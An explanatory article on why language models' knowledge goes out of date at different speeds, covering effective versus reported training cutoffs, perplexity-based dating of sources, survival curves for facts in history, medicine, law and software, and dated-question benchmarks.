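# How a language model's knowledge goes out of date at different speeds: history, general facts and software versions

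## Why a language model's knowledge has no single date

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word, and a chatbot writes its answers by repeating that step. The model can answer factual questions because its developer trained it on a very large amount of text. After the date when that training stops, some of the model's answers can go out of date within weeks, while others never will.

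Llama-2-7B-Chat is a small chat model that Meta released in July 2023. Its main training text ends in September 2022, but its knowledge goes out of date at different speeds. Britain and the United States signed the treaty that ended the American War of Independence in 1783, and that date will not change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answered Tom Wolf, who held the office in September 2022 and handed it to Josh Shapiro four months later. The newest version of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, that the main training text could contain is 1.5.0, from September 2022. Version 1.5.1 followed in October and version 2.0 the next April, so the model's knowledge of pandas was already a major version behind when Meta released the model.

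### How texts of many dates end up in one set of weights

During training, a language model predicts each next word of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. The model learns facts as a by-product, because predicting the end of "The capital of France is" well requires favouring "Paris". Knowledge in the weights means what a model can answer without looking anything up. Sentences from 2009 and 2022 adjust the same weights, and the training procedure does not label a fact with the date of the document it came from.

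Training documents age in different ways. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that editors keep revising, such as Wikipedia and legal texts, from sources that only grow, such as newspapers, and from books, which stay the same. Much of a modern training mixture comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte mixture used to train several early open models, combined 22 collections, including random samples of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2020 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020.

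After this main phase, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model for a shorter period on example conversations and then release it. Its weights normally stay fixed after release. Training again from the start is very expensive, and training further on new text alone risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material damages what the model learned before. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as a reason why developers rarely make major updates to a released model. The usual remedy in the meantime is retrieval, in which the system responds to a question by finding documents, through web search or in a private database, and adding them to the model's input so that the model does not have to rely on memory. Retrieval affects only that answer and does not change the weights.

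A model that has learned from such a mixture does not contain one consistent "now". The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 2, an open family of models whose training data ends in December 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the current year in two small versions of it, with one and seven billion weights, and got several answers:

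- Verb tense. After "In 1960 there" a model continues with "was", and after a year far in the future with "will" or "is". The switch came at 2023 in the smaller version and 2024 in the larger.
- Direct questions. Before fine-tuning, the two versions gave years that averaged 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning, both gave 2023 every time.
- Recurring facts, such as the latest Olympic host or the German chancellor. Eighteen of these implied no single year. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the current answer on 4% of prompts, a real but older answer on 81% and an invalid one on the rest.

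The most common year in the pre-training text was 2008 in one stage and 2010 in the other. Small models recall recent facts worse than large ones, so the 81% does not indicate the error rate of a leading system in 2026. The disagreement between the measures matters more, and telling the model a different date does not remove it. When the researchers put a new year in the prompt, the year the model stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense did so in only 1.7%.

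### What a reported cutoff covers

A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for the whole model. Other companies define their dates differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is complete enough to rely on. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, five months before the end of the training data, which Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives as July 2025. Someone comparing Haiku with another company's model could reach different conclusions depending on which date they used. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) criticise vendors' dates for the same reason in *FinCutBench*.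 Many models have no published date. Jozefiak (2026) checked 20 current models in September 2026 for *How stale is your AI?*, a personal website, and found a published date for only ten.

Even a precise cutoff date only rules out knowledge of later events, apart from anything that fine-tuning added. It does not show how much text the developer collected from each month, which version of each source it included, or which of several versions the model will repeat. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a 2023 cutoff whose knowledge of the tax code matches 2022. They call the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a source the effective cutoff for that source. It can be years before the reported cutoff.

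### Perplexity

Researchers can detect such a mismatch without asking the model any question. They give it a text and measure how improbable the model finds each word. The summary figure is perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words (in practice tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and p is the probability that the model assigns to word i after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every word with certainty. Lower values mean that the text is closer to what the model learned. With invented probabilities for two four-word sentences:

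- "The governor is Wolf": 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2.
- "The governor is Shapiro": 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.03125 gives a perplexity of 4.

The sentences differ in one word, and the lower figure means the Wolf version is more familiar to the model. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale, using monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. Perplexity measures familiarity rather than truth, so it can be very low for an outdated page.

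### Three causes that look alike

When a model names the wrong governor, the user sees only a wrong name. It can have three quite different histories.

Fact drift is a change in the true answer to a question between the model's cutoff and the day the question is asked. Elbadry and colleagues write this condition as a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, now), where φ is the fact, a\* is the true answer at a given time and τ is the model's cutoff. The condition doesn't depend on what the model learned, so a fact can drift even if the model never had the right answer. Better training data could not have prevented the resulting error, because the new answer did not exist at the cutoff.

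Outdated knowledge can affect a model's answer even when the question doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds. The European Union had made 15 µg/dL its limit value in February 2024, after the model's training text ended, but the answer did not reflect this change or express any doubt.

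**The training data was thin or old.** The right answer existed before the cutoff, but the model saw little or nothing of it. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". Recent events are thinly covered because people keep writing about an event for years, and a model trained in July has seen only the first few weeks of writing about June. A model's knowledge therefore tends to fade over the months before its cutoff. *FinCutBench*, a set of 9,000 dated questions on financial facts, allows for this by fitting a period of steady decline between a high and a low level of accuracy.

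The period of thin knowledge before a model's cutoff can be long. On the news questions of *LLMLagBench*, Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Refusals account for part of the drop from 1.25 to 0.93, since the model declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second. The scores alone therefore overstate how much it had failed to learn.

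**The training data may contain several versions of a fact, and the model tends to give the most common one.** Suppose ten otherwise indistinguishable training documents name a country's prime minister, eight of them the former one and two the current one. A model that predicts these documents as well as possible assigns 80% probability to the former prime minister's name and 20% to the current one's. If it answers with its most probable word, it names the former prime minister, even though it has also learned the current one's name.

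Real training data mixes old and new versions of the same documents. RedPajama, an open mixture, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The old versions came from web crawls, because a crawl made in 2023 also picks up copies of pages from as far back as 2016. Deduplication filters missed many duplicates, including a pair of texts that differed only in spacing. The model trained on RedPajama had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from mid-2019.

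Two sets of Pythia models support the view that the number of copies determines which date a model matches. The Pile contains three copies of its March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and the Pythia models trained on it match March 2020 sharply. Those trained on a de-duplicated Pile, without the extra copies, match an earlier date.

Vietnam merged many of its provinces and redrew its administrative map in 2025, and some current models know both the old map and the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on units that the reform had absorbed. When the prompt contained no date, twelve of them gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. The other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6–70% of the time, and 0–38% of the time when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gave a date after the reform. Adding a date cannot teach a model the new map, so these four had already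 learned it but used the old one by default. *ViAdminShift* attributes this to the abundance of older text about the old map, which is plausible, but nobody measured the training data.

Software follows the same pattern. *LibEvoBench* (2026) compares library functions that stay identical across versions with functions that change. For models whose training cutoff falls within the period the benchmark covers, scores on the changing functions drop by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points across releases after it. Fact drift cannot explain the 4.8-point drop. Scores on the unchanging functions stay flat, which fits the idea that old and new versions compete, since old and new code are the same for those functions. But sparse data on the newest releases would produce much the same curve, and the scores do not distinguish between the two explanations. Models' tendency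 to choose old package versions when they write code may have the same cause.

### Telling the causes apart

Elbadry and colleagues use an example to show how much we can learn about the date of a model's knowledge from a single answer. Coach A led a team until 2020, coach B led it from 2020 to 2023, and coach C has led it since then. In 2026, someone asks the model who the coach is.

| Model's cutoff | Answer | Has the fact drifted? | Likely cause |
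|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | No | None: the answer is right |
| 2024 | A or B | No | Thin data or competing versions |
| 2022 | B | Yes | Fact drift alone |
| 2022 | A | Yes | Fact drift, on top of thin data or competing versions |
| 2022 | D, who never coached the team | Yes | Probably an invented answer |

A and B are outdated answers that were right at earlier dates. D was never right, although a gap in the records could make a real coach look invented. The fourth row is the easiest to misread. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Thomas Tuchel, whom the club had dismissed in December 2020. The correct answer had drifted since the model's cutoff, but Tuchel was already wrong at the cutoff. An engineer who counted the error as drift alone would miss the fault in the data.

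Dates alone cannot show whether a model gives an outdated answer because it saw too little data about the new fact or because it learned competing versions. Telling these apart takes a second question, after the plain one, that includes a date or names the event. If the model then answers correctly, it already knew the answer. Either question can mislead on its own. *ViAdminShift* warns that a plain question makes most models that know the new map look outdated, while a question that names the reform makes them look more up to date than they will be for a user who types in an old address.

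### The order of work

The causes need different remedies, which suggests an order for measuring the unevenness or correcting for it. The first step is to find how fast each kind of fact changes, because public records such as lists of office-holders and release histories show this without any access to the model, and it determines how much fact drift to expect. The second step is to find where the model's knowledge of each source ends, because drift counts from that point and the reported cutoff may be later. The last step is to ask the model dated questions to see what it answers and whether its errors are outdated or invented.

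With those results, an operator can decide which answers to check. Checking everything takes time and money, and the model's tone doesn't help because outdated answers sound as fluent and confident as correct ones. Retrieval can supply a fact that has changed or that the model never learned, provided the documents it finds are current. If the model has learned the right answer but tends to give a more common outdated one, adding a date to the prompt is sometimes enough. Retraining is the only one of these remedies that changes the weights, and it brings back the problem of forgetting, because updating the model's knowledge of software versions can damage its knowledge of history.

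## Measuring how fast each kind of fact changes

The method for measuring how fast facts change comes from medical statistics, where researchers follow a group of patients and calculate what share is still alive after each year. For facts, researchers start with a set of statements that were all true on one date and calculate what share is still true at later dates. A plot of that share against time is a survival curve, and the half-life is the time the curve takes to fall to 50%.

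Some facts are still true when a study ends, so nobody yet knows how long they will last. Leaving them out makes facts look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a researcher follows five mayors. Three leave office, after one, three and four years. The other two are still in office when the study ends, one after five years and the other, who took office later, after two. The three completed terms have a median of three years. The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts every mayor for as long as the researcher could observe them. Four of five mayors remain after the first departure, two of the three still under observation after the second, and one of two after the third. Multiplying these shares in turn gives an estimated 80% still in office after one year, 53% after three and 27% after four. The share first falls below half at four years, so the half-life is four years.

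### Half-life at a constant rate

The simplest survival curve assumes a constant rate of change r: a fact's chance of changing in the next month is the same whether the fact is a week old or ten years old. The share still true after t years is then

S(t) = exp(−rt)

Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. At a rate of 0.1 per year, the half-life is 6.9 years.

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. For each time-dependent question, paid workers wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of both. The same two researchers returned to the set in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), which is about predicting how long a fact will last so that a system can lower its confidence in old answers. Of 322 questions, 157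 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018, and 165 had the same one. At a constant rate:

- Share still true after three years: 165 / 322 = 0.512
- Rate: −ln(0.512) / 3 = 0.223 per year
- Half-life: 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1 years

This half-life applies only to questions that annotators picked because their answers can change. In the collections that Zhang and Choi examined, at least 10% of questions were of this kind. If exactly 10% of a collection's questions are of this kind, and their answers change at the same rate as those of the 322, only about 5% of all its answers change in three years.

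### Why an average misleads

Even a correct average can describe none of the facts in a set. Take a domain in which 80% of facts are permanent and 20% have a half-life of one year. After two years the share still true is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%, which sounds healthy, yet the volatile fifth has lost three quarters of its answers. Someone who saw only the 85% and assumed a constant rate would calculate a half-life of 8.5 years and get the later years badly wrong:

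| Years | Actually still true | Implied by one constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 81% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 44% |

The real domain has no half-life, because its curve never falls below 80%. The single rate also implies that after two years every fact has an 85% chance of being true, but the permanent facts are certain to be true and the volatile ones have a 25% chance.

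Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, simulated a search system with 118,247 dated facts of four kinds, from near-permanent ones to readings that expire within weeks. The study scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well it put the current facts first. A ranking that ignored age scored 0.274. Marking all facts down with age at the same rate cut the score to 0.015, because it ranked old facts that were still true too low. Using a separate rate for each kind of fact brought the score back up to 0.241. Also adjusting those rates for the setting and the individual subject raised it to 0.260, which on this measure was still no better than ignoring age.

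### Changes that come on known dates

A constant rate also fails to describe facts that change on a schedule. Zhang and Choi give the example of the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens, which was true for four years and became false on a date known in advance. Elections, sports seasons and many software releases also change facts on scheduled dates.

Suppose that a country elects all its mayors on one day every four years and that half of them lose. The half-life is four years, and a constant rate would imply that 3% of the names go wrong in any two months. But if a model's knowledge ends one month before the new mayors take office, half of the names are wrong two months later, and if it ends one month after, every name stays right for nearly four years. The chance that a scheduled fact is out of date depends on whether a changeover date falls between the model's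 cutoff and the day of the question. Pennsylvania does not let a governor serve more than two terms in a row, so it was already certain in September 2022 that Tom Wolf, then in his second term, would leave office the following January.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) groups changed answers by how predictable the change was. It classes the host of the next Winter Olympics as an expected change, the club a footballer is on loan to or the holder of a government post as an occasional one, and Africa's largest economy as a less predictable one. The paper corrected an older question set's answer for the Winter Olympics from Beijing to Milan. Milan's Games took place in February 2026, so the answer is now the French Alps, the hosts for 2030. For scheduled changes like this, a calendar is more useful than any fitted rate, though it cannot cover unscheduled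 changes such as a minister's resignation.

### Shelf lives on Wikipedia

Karhade also measured how long facts last in 107 Wikipedia articles, on subjects as different as the speed of light, the French Revolution, NATO, ChatGPT and Elon Musk. Karhade fetched up to 500 revisions of each article, sampled 50 of them evenly across its history and extracted 11,157 facts from the opening sentences, section summaries, infoboxes (the panels of structured data beside the text) and article categories. A fact's shelf life ends when a later revision replaces it with meaningfully different text.

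| Type of content | Facts | Median shelf life | Share superseded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as "British scientists" | 535 | 7,358 days | 0% |
| Infobox fields | 325 | 3,650 days | 37% |
| Section summaries | 8,601 | 93 days | 65% |
| Opening sentences | 1,696 | 43 days | 92% |

The order is believable, but the numbers do not measure how long facts stay true. Karhade's program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and counted a text as superseded if it lay further than a set distance from the one before. An opening sentence can therefore count as superseded when an editor rephrases it without changing any fact. Karhade attributes the turnover of opening sentences to evolving understanding, but that can hardly explain a 92% rate in a sample that includes the Roman Empire and the speed of light.

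Another problem with the medians is that many facts had not been replaced when the study ended. Editors never replaced any of the categories, so 7,358 days is only how long they had lasted by then. Most infobox fields were also still in place. Where many texts had changed, the raw medians are probably too short. For facts that Karhade labels main article content, the study gives a median of 80 days, while its fitted survival curve implies about 190. Part of that gap may come from the curve's poor fit, since Karhade found that a different type of curve matched the data better.

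The fitted curves have the form S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ), where τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. With κ = 1, facts change at a constant rate. Below 1, they become less likely to change as they age, and above 1, more likely. On Wikipedia, κ was between 0.17 and 0.35 in every group that had changes to fit. Karhade concludes that knowledge that has survived longer is safer, which is right as a prediction even if individual facts don't become more secure with age. In the 80/20 example above, 10% of the facts change in the first year, 5.6% of the remainder in the second and 2.9% in the third, only because the volatile facts drop out and the permanent ones stay.

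*DYNAMICQA* (2024) estimates how changeable a fact is from the number of edits to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers and automated programs maintain. But Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *WiDiff* that while some Wikidata edits record real events, others are corrections, vandalism or disputes about how to represent a fact. *HALO* (2025) comes closer to measuring real changes because it counts an update only when the value itself changes, for example from one club to another, though a corrected mistake would still count. It derives a half-life from the average time between updates.

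Wikidata's end dates are a better measure of how often facts change than its edits. Cortés and colleagues describe how a statement can include the dates between which it held, and how editors can keep an old value in the database while marking the current one as preferred. Someone who wants to know how often governors change can count the end dates. An end date also gives the time of the change itself, not just the time somebody recorded it.

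### History

Pletenev and colleagues class the dates of past events as unchanging, though historians can still correct them. Most accounts date the eruption of Vesuvius that buried Pompeii to 24 August 79, following copies of a letter by Pliny the Younger. In 2018 archaeologists found a charcoal inscription there with a date in mid-October, and many now favour the autumn. The year is not disputed, so an answer that gives only the year is less likely to need correcting than one that gives the day.

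Superlatives can go out of date even when they concern the distant past. Until 2017 the oldest known fossils of our species came from Ethiopia and were about 195,000 years old. Researchers then dated fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco to about 300,000 years. This changed the answer to "What are the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*?" without changing the age of the Ethiopian bones. The answer to any question with "oldest known", "largest known" or "earliest surviving" in it depends on what has been found so far. These changes follow no schedule, and a new find can only make the oldest known example older.

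Interpretations, such as explanations of why the Roman Empire fell, have no survival curve because the method only works for answers that can be true on one day and false on another. Historians hold several explanations at once and shift their emphasis over decades, so a model's account can reflect an older consensus even if all its dates are correct.

New events also add to history. A question about an event after the cutoff has no earlier answer that could have changed, so it does not belong in a count of changed facts. Zhang and Choi exclude such questions for this reason and give the price of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example.

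### Office-holders, records and other general facts

Lists of office-holders give exact dates, but the rate of turnover can itself change. Britain changed its prime minister twice between June 1997 and June 2016, a half-life of about 6.6 years. It did so five times from July 2016 to the end of 2024, a half-life of about 1.2 years. These figures are rough because they come from few events, but a rate measured in the first period would have been more than five times too low for the second. Pooling many similar offices gives a steadier average, but that average describes any one office less well.

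Start dates also need checking, because some answers in a dataset may already be out of date when it is published. Pletenev and colleagues list an outdated answer from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions published in 2017, that names Dominic Grieve as attorney general for England and Wales. Grieve left that office in 2014, so counting his departure as a change since 2017 would overestimate the rate of change.

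Sports records don't change at fixed intervals, but the standings show which ones are at risk. Reggie Miller held the career record for three-point shots in American professional basketball in 2005, and Ray Allen held it in 2014. A career record like this can be broken only when an active player is close to it.

Some general facts that look permanent do change. Zhang and Choi mention the capital of Kazakhstan as a case where an annotator needs to know the country's history. The city was called Astana in 2018, was renamed Nur-Sultan in 2019 and became Astana again in 2022. An answer from 2018 was therefore wrong in 2021 but right in 2023. A survival curve removes a fact at its first change, so it can't show that an old answer has become correct again.

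### Medicine

Medicine has better measurements than the other domains, though they depend heavily on what counts as a change. A systematic review combines the results of all the trials on one question. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 until new evidence gave a reason to update them, such as a shift of at least 50% in the size of the effect or new information about harm. This took a median of 5.5 years. A constant rate with that half-life would give 22% of reviews a reason to update within two years, close to the observed 23%. Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached that point at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

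A systematic review can need an update even though its conclusions still hold. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (2019), Bastian, Doust and colleagues examined 177 reviews updated in 2003 by Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. The conclusions changed in a major way in 2.8% of them, or about five reviews. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated, but they caution that an old review may still be right because no important new evidence has appeared.

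Asking experts whether a conclusion is still true gives a much longer half-life. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, took the main conclusions of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999 and had liver specialists judge them without seeing their dates or authors. By 2009 the panel considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete but not false, and 21% false, and the half-life was 45 years. At a constant rate of loss, 73% of conclusions would have survived for 20 years and 54% for 40, but the actual figures were 85% and 52%. The uneven loss may reflect a difference between generations of research, since only the older articles had been in print for 40 years, and their methods were weaker.

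The 45-year figure may also be an artefact of who judged the conclusions and when. The specialists gave their first verdicts in 2000 and could revise them in 2009. A half-life of 45 years implies that about 13% of the conclusions they considered true in 2000 would fail by 2009. By Poynard and colleagues' counts, three of about 285 did, or 1%. Either conclusions in this field stay true for much longer than 45 years, or specialists rarely change an earlier verdict when they can see it.

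Practical advice can change much faster. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations that NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, monitored continuously. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years, compared with five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days and other treatment advice 775. Half of the recommendations had gone by day 739 and three quarters by day 781, whereas at a constant rate it would have taken until about day 1,478 for three quarters to go. NICE withdrew many recommendations on how to organise services, and withdrawing them in batches would produce such a sudden drop.

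McFarlane and colleagues separate minor updates, such as clearer wording or a repaired link, from major ones that follow a new review of the evidence or a withdrawal. Minor updates came after a median of 100 days and major ones after 739. Counting every edit would have mixed editorial fixes with changes in medical advice. Even a major update could leave the wording unchanged, so 739 days is not the half-life of correct advice. For a model that answers clinical questions, it is more useful to count only the recommendations that have changed what a doctor should do.

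### Law, science and software

Karhade expects tax regulations to change often and constitutional principles to last for decades, but did not measure any legal texts. American law fits this expectation, since the tax authority adjusts income tax brackets for inflation every January, while the last amendment to the Constitution dates from 1992. Legal changes usually take effect on a set date, often months after the legislature passes them. A model can therefore make the mistake of giving a new rule before it applies, as well as giving an old rule after it has been replaced. Court rulings can change the law without such notice.

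In science, a question can be about nature or about what people know of it. The speed of light has been fixed at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second since 1983, when an international agreement defined the metre in terms of it. The number of known moons of Saturn rose from 146 to 274 in March 2025, although the moons were not new. Counts of this kind jump when researchers publish survey results, so an average rate describes them poorly. Textbook explanations change more slowly, and the distinction Poynard's panel made between "obsolete" and "false" would suit them, because a later theory often narrows the scope of an earlier one without refuting it.

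Software has the most complete records, since package indexes store the release date of every version. The latest version of pandas changed four times in under seven months, going from 1.5.0 to 2.0. The latest major version changed once in the same period, and the release date of 1.5.0, September 2022, will never change. Even after a major release, much old code keeps working, because only some of a library's functions change.

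A plain survival curve for a software version drops to zero at the first new release, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is one patch behind from one that is two major versions behind. It is better to record the number and size of the releases since the remembered version, because code written for that version often breaks after a major release but rarely after a patch.

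## Finding where a model's knowledge of each source ends

We can use a library's release history to count the versions a model has missed only if we know when the model's knowledge of that library ends. Working out how out of date a model is on an encyclopedia or a newspaper also requires this date, which can differ for each source. Cheng and colleagues estimate it from outside the model, by measuring how familiar the model is with successive versions of the same documents.

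### Comparing versions of the same documents

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of documents and fetch each one as it stood in every month. Cheng and colleagues took the most edited pages on English Wikipedia and left out 100 that did not yet exist in 2016.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the opening of every version. They used the first 512 tokens.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and average the rest.
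4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the model's lowest month is 0 and its highest is 1: (PPL − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
5. Take the month at 0 as the effective cutoff for that source.

The third step deals with accidents, such as a page that an editor turned into a redirect for one month. If 38 of 40 pages average 10.8 and the other two measure 3 and 400, the plain average is 20.3 and the trimmed one is 10.8. The fourth step makes models comparable, because raw perplexities also depend on a model's size and training data. The figures below are invented:

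| Version of the pages | Model A, average | Model A, rescaled | Model B, average | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 9.06 | 0.6 |
| July 2021 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 9.03 | 0.3 |
| January 2022 | 10.8 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 |
| July 2022 | 11.0 | 0.1 | 9.01 | 0.1 |
| January 2023 | 12.8 | 1 | 9.10 | 1 |

Both models have an effective cutoff of January 2022, even if their developers report a date in 2023. Perplexity is almost as low for July 2022, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading such a nearly flat minimum as a range of dates. Rescaling also hides how much perplexity differs between versions. Model A's perplexity is 19% higher on its least familiar version than on its most familiar one, but the difference for Model B is only 1%, so Model B's minimum could easily be noise. It is safer to report the raw averages as well.

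A newspaper has no successive versions to compare, so the researchers used a different set of 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl ended. This variant is weaker in one respect, because perplexity can also change when the newspaper's topics change.

The Wikipedia version needs less data than the original study used. The minimum stayed at the same date with as few as 100 pages and became unreliable at 50. Models of different sizes trained on the same data also had their minimum at the same date, though the smaller models' curves were more erratic.

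### What the method found in early open models

The study covers models from 2021 to early 2024, so its results are dated, but the models' developers had published or described the training data, so the method can be checked.

| Models | Wikipedia text in the training data | Where perplexity was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Three copies from March 2020, some web crawl | March 2020, sharply |
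| FalconRW | Nothing from wikipedia.org | Around January 2020, but low from late 2019 to early 2021 |
| RedPajama | One copy from March 2023, five web crawls from 2019 to 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| LLaMA | One copy from August 2022, five web crawls from 2017 to 2020 | A few months before RedPajama |
| OLMo | One copy from March 2023, 20 web crawls up to 2023 | Later than RedPajama |

The last three models also trained on C4, a cleaned web crawl from April 2019, and Cheng and colleagues think it pulled all three minima towards that date. FalconRW's developers removed every page from wikipedia.org, but the model still learned Wikipedia articles from other websites that republish them. Excluding a source by its web address therefore doesn't keep its content out of the model, and the remaining copies may be older than the original.

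### Old pages and missed duplicates

To find out why RedPajama matched 2019, the researchers searched the training sets, nearly four trillion tokens in all, for Wikipedia text. They used the opening of each page as a query and kept the ten best results. They counted a result as a version of the page if changing no more than about 20% of its characters would turn it into one, and assigned it to the month whose version it resembled most. The months with the most copies generally had the lowest perplexity.

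The first cause is that every new web crawl picks up old pages along with new ones, so adding newer crawls also adds the old pages again.

Even deduplication filters that sound strict missed many repeats. C4's filter kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, and RedPajama's worked paragraph by paragraph, but exact or nearly exact copies of whole documents remained. Some pairs differed only in their citation numbers.

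Removing duplicates successfully can also move the date, as it did for the models trained on the de-duplicated Pile. A filter that compares wording doesn't favor the newer of two near-identical pages. If it keeps the 2018 version of an article and drops the 2022 one, it removes the updated sentences. Developers could prevent this by comparing dates as well as text, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. Anthropic (2026) lists deduplication among the cleaning methods for its autumn 2026 models in its Transparency Hub but doesn't say which version it keeps.

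### What a perplexity minimum cannot show

The calculation needs the probability that the model gave to each token, and companies that sell online access to a model often don't provide it. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model whose weights are published, but confirming the result also requires the training data. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, researcher Marc Marone explains that his team also tested some closed models but could not verify those findings.

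A minimum marks the version that the model matches best, which can be much earlier than the latest version it learned from. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 Wikipedia, so the model may know some facts from 2022 even though its minimum, and therefore its effective cutoff, is in 2019. But it will tend towards older answers.

Perplexity on a text also doesn't directly measure whether a model can answer questions about it. When a governor leaves office, only a few words on a page may change, while the other 500 tokens affect the perplexity just as before. Changes further down the page have no effect, because only the opening is measured. A model may also assign a high probability to a sentence but fail to produce the fact it contains when asked.

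A model's scores on an encyclopedia can stay flat over time because the new pages contain little new information. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, scored models in bits per character, a relative of perplexity that divides by the length of the text so that models which split words differently can be compared. The scores stayed nearly flat over time on Wikipedia text but got worse on BBC news. When they had GPT-4o sort about 500 recent texts from each source, it classed 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92% of the BBC texts as recent. One "new" Wikipedia page from January 2017 was an article on the history of India.

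Writing style can mislead in the other direction. On scientific papers, the same measure fell sharply around March 2024, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like chatbots. Text that is easier to predict for this reason would give a model a later effective cutoff, even though the model had learned nothing more.

### Asking about dated events

Testing a model by asking it questions doesn't require token probabilities. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to turn the stories into about 8,400 candidate questions, then kept 1,713, or about seven a week, whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 but accepted one about the date the actor Adan Canto died.

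Each model had to answer briefly or write that it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 graded every answer against a reference answer, scoring it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. On 500 questions, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The PELT algorithm then looked for breaks in the sequence of scores. It divides the sequence into segments, adds up the squared distances between the scores and the average of their segment, and adds a fixed penalty for every break. It chooses the division with the lowest total. Take the invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared distances add up to 6. With a break in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25 and the squared distances add up to 1.5. The break reduces the sum by 4.5, so the algorithm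 keeps it if the penalty is less than 4.5. The number of breaks doesn't have to be set in advance.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer when asked | Breaks found | Average score before the first break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 1.41 |
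| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 0.36 |

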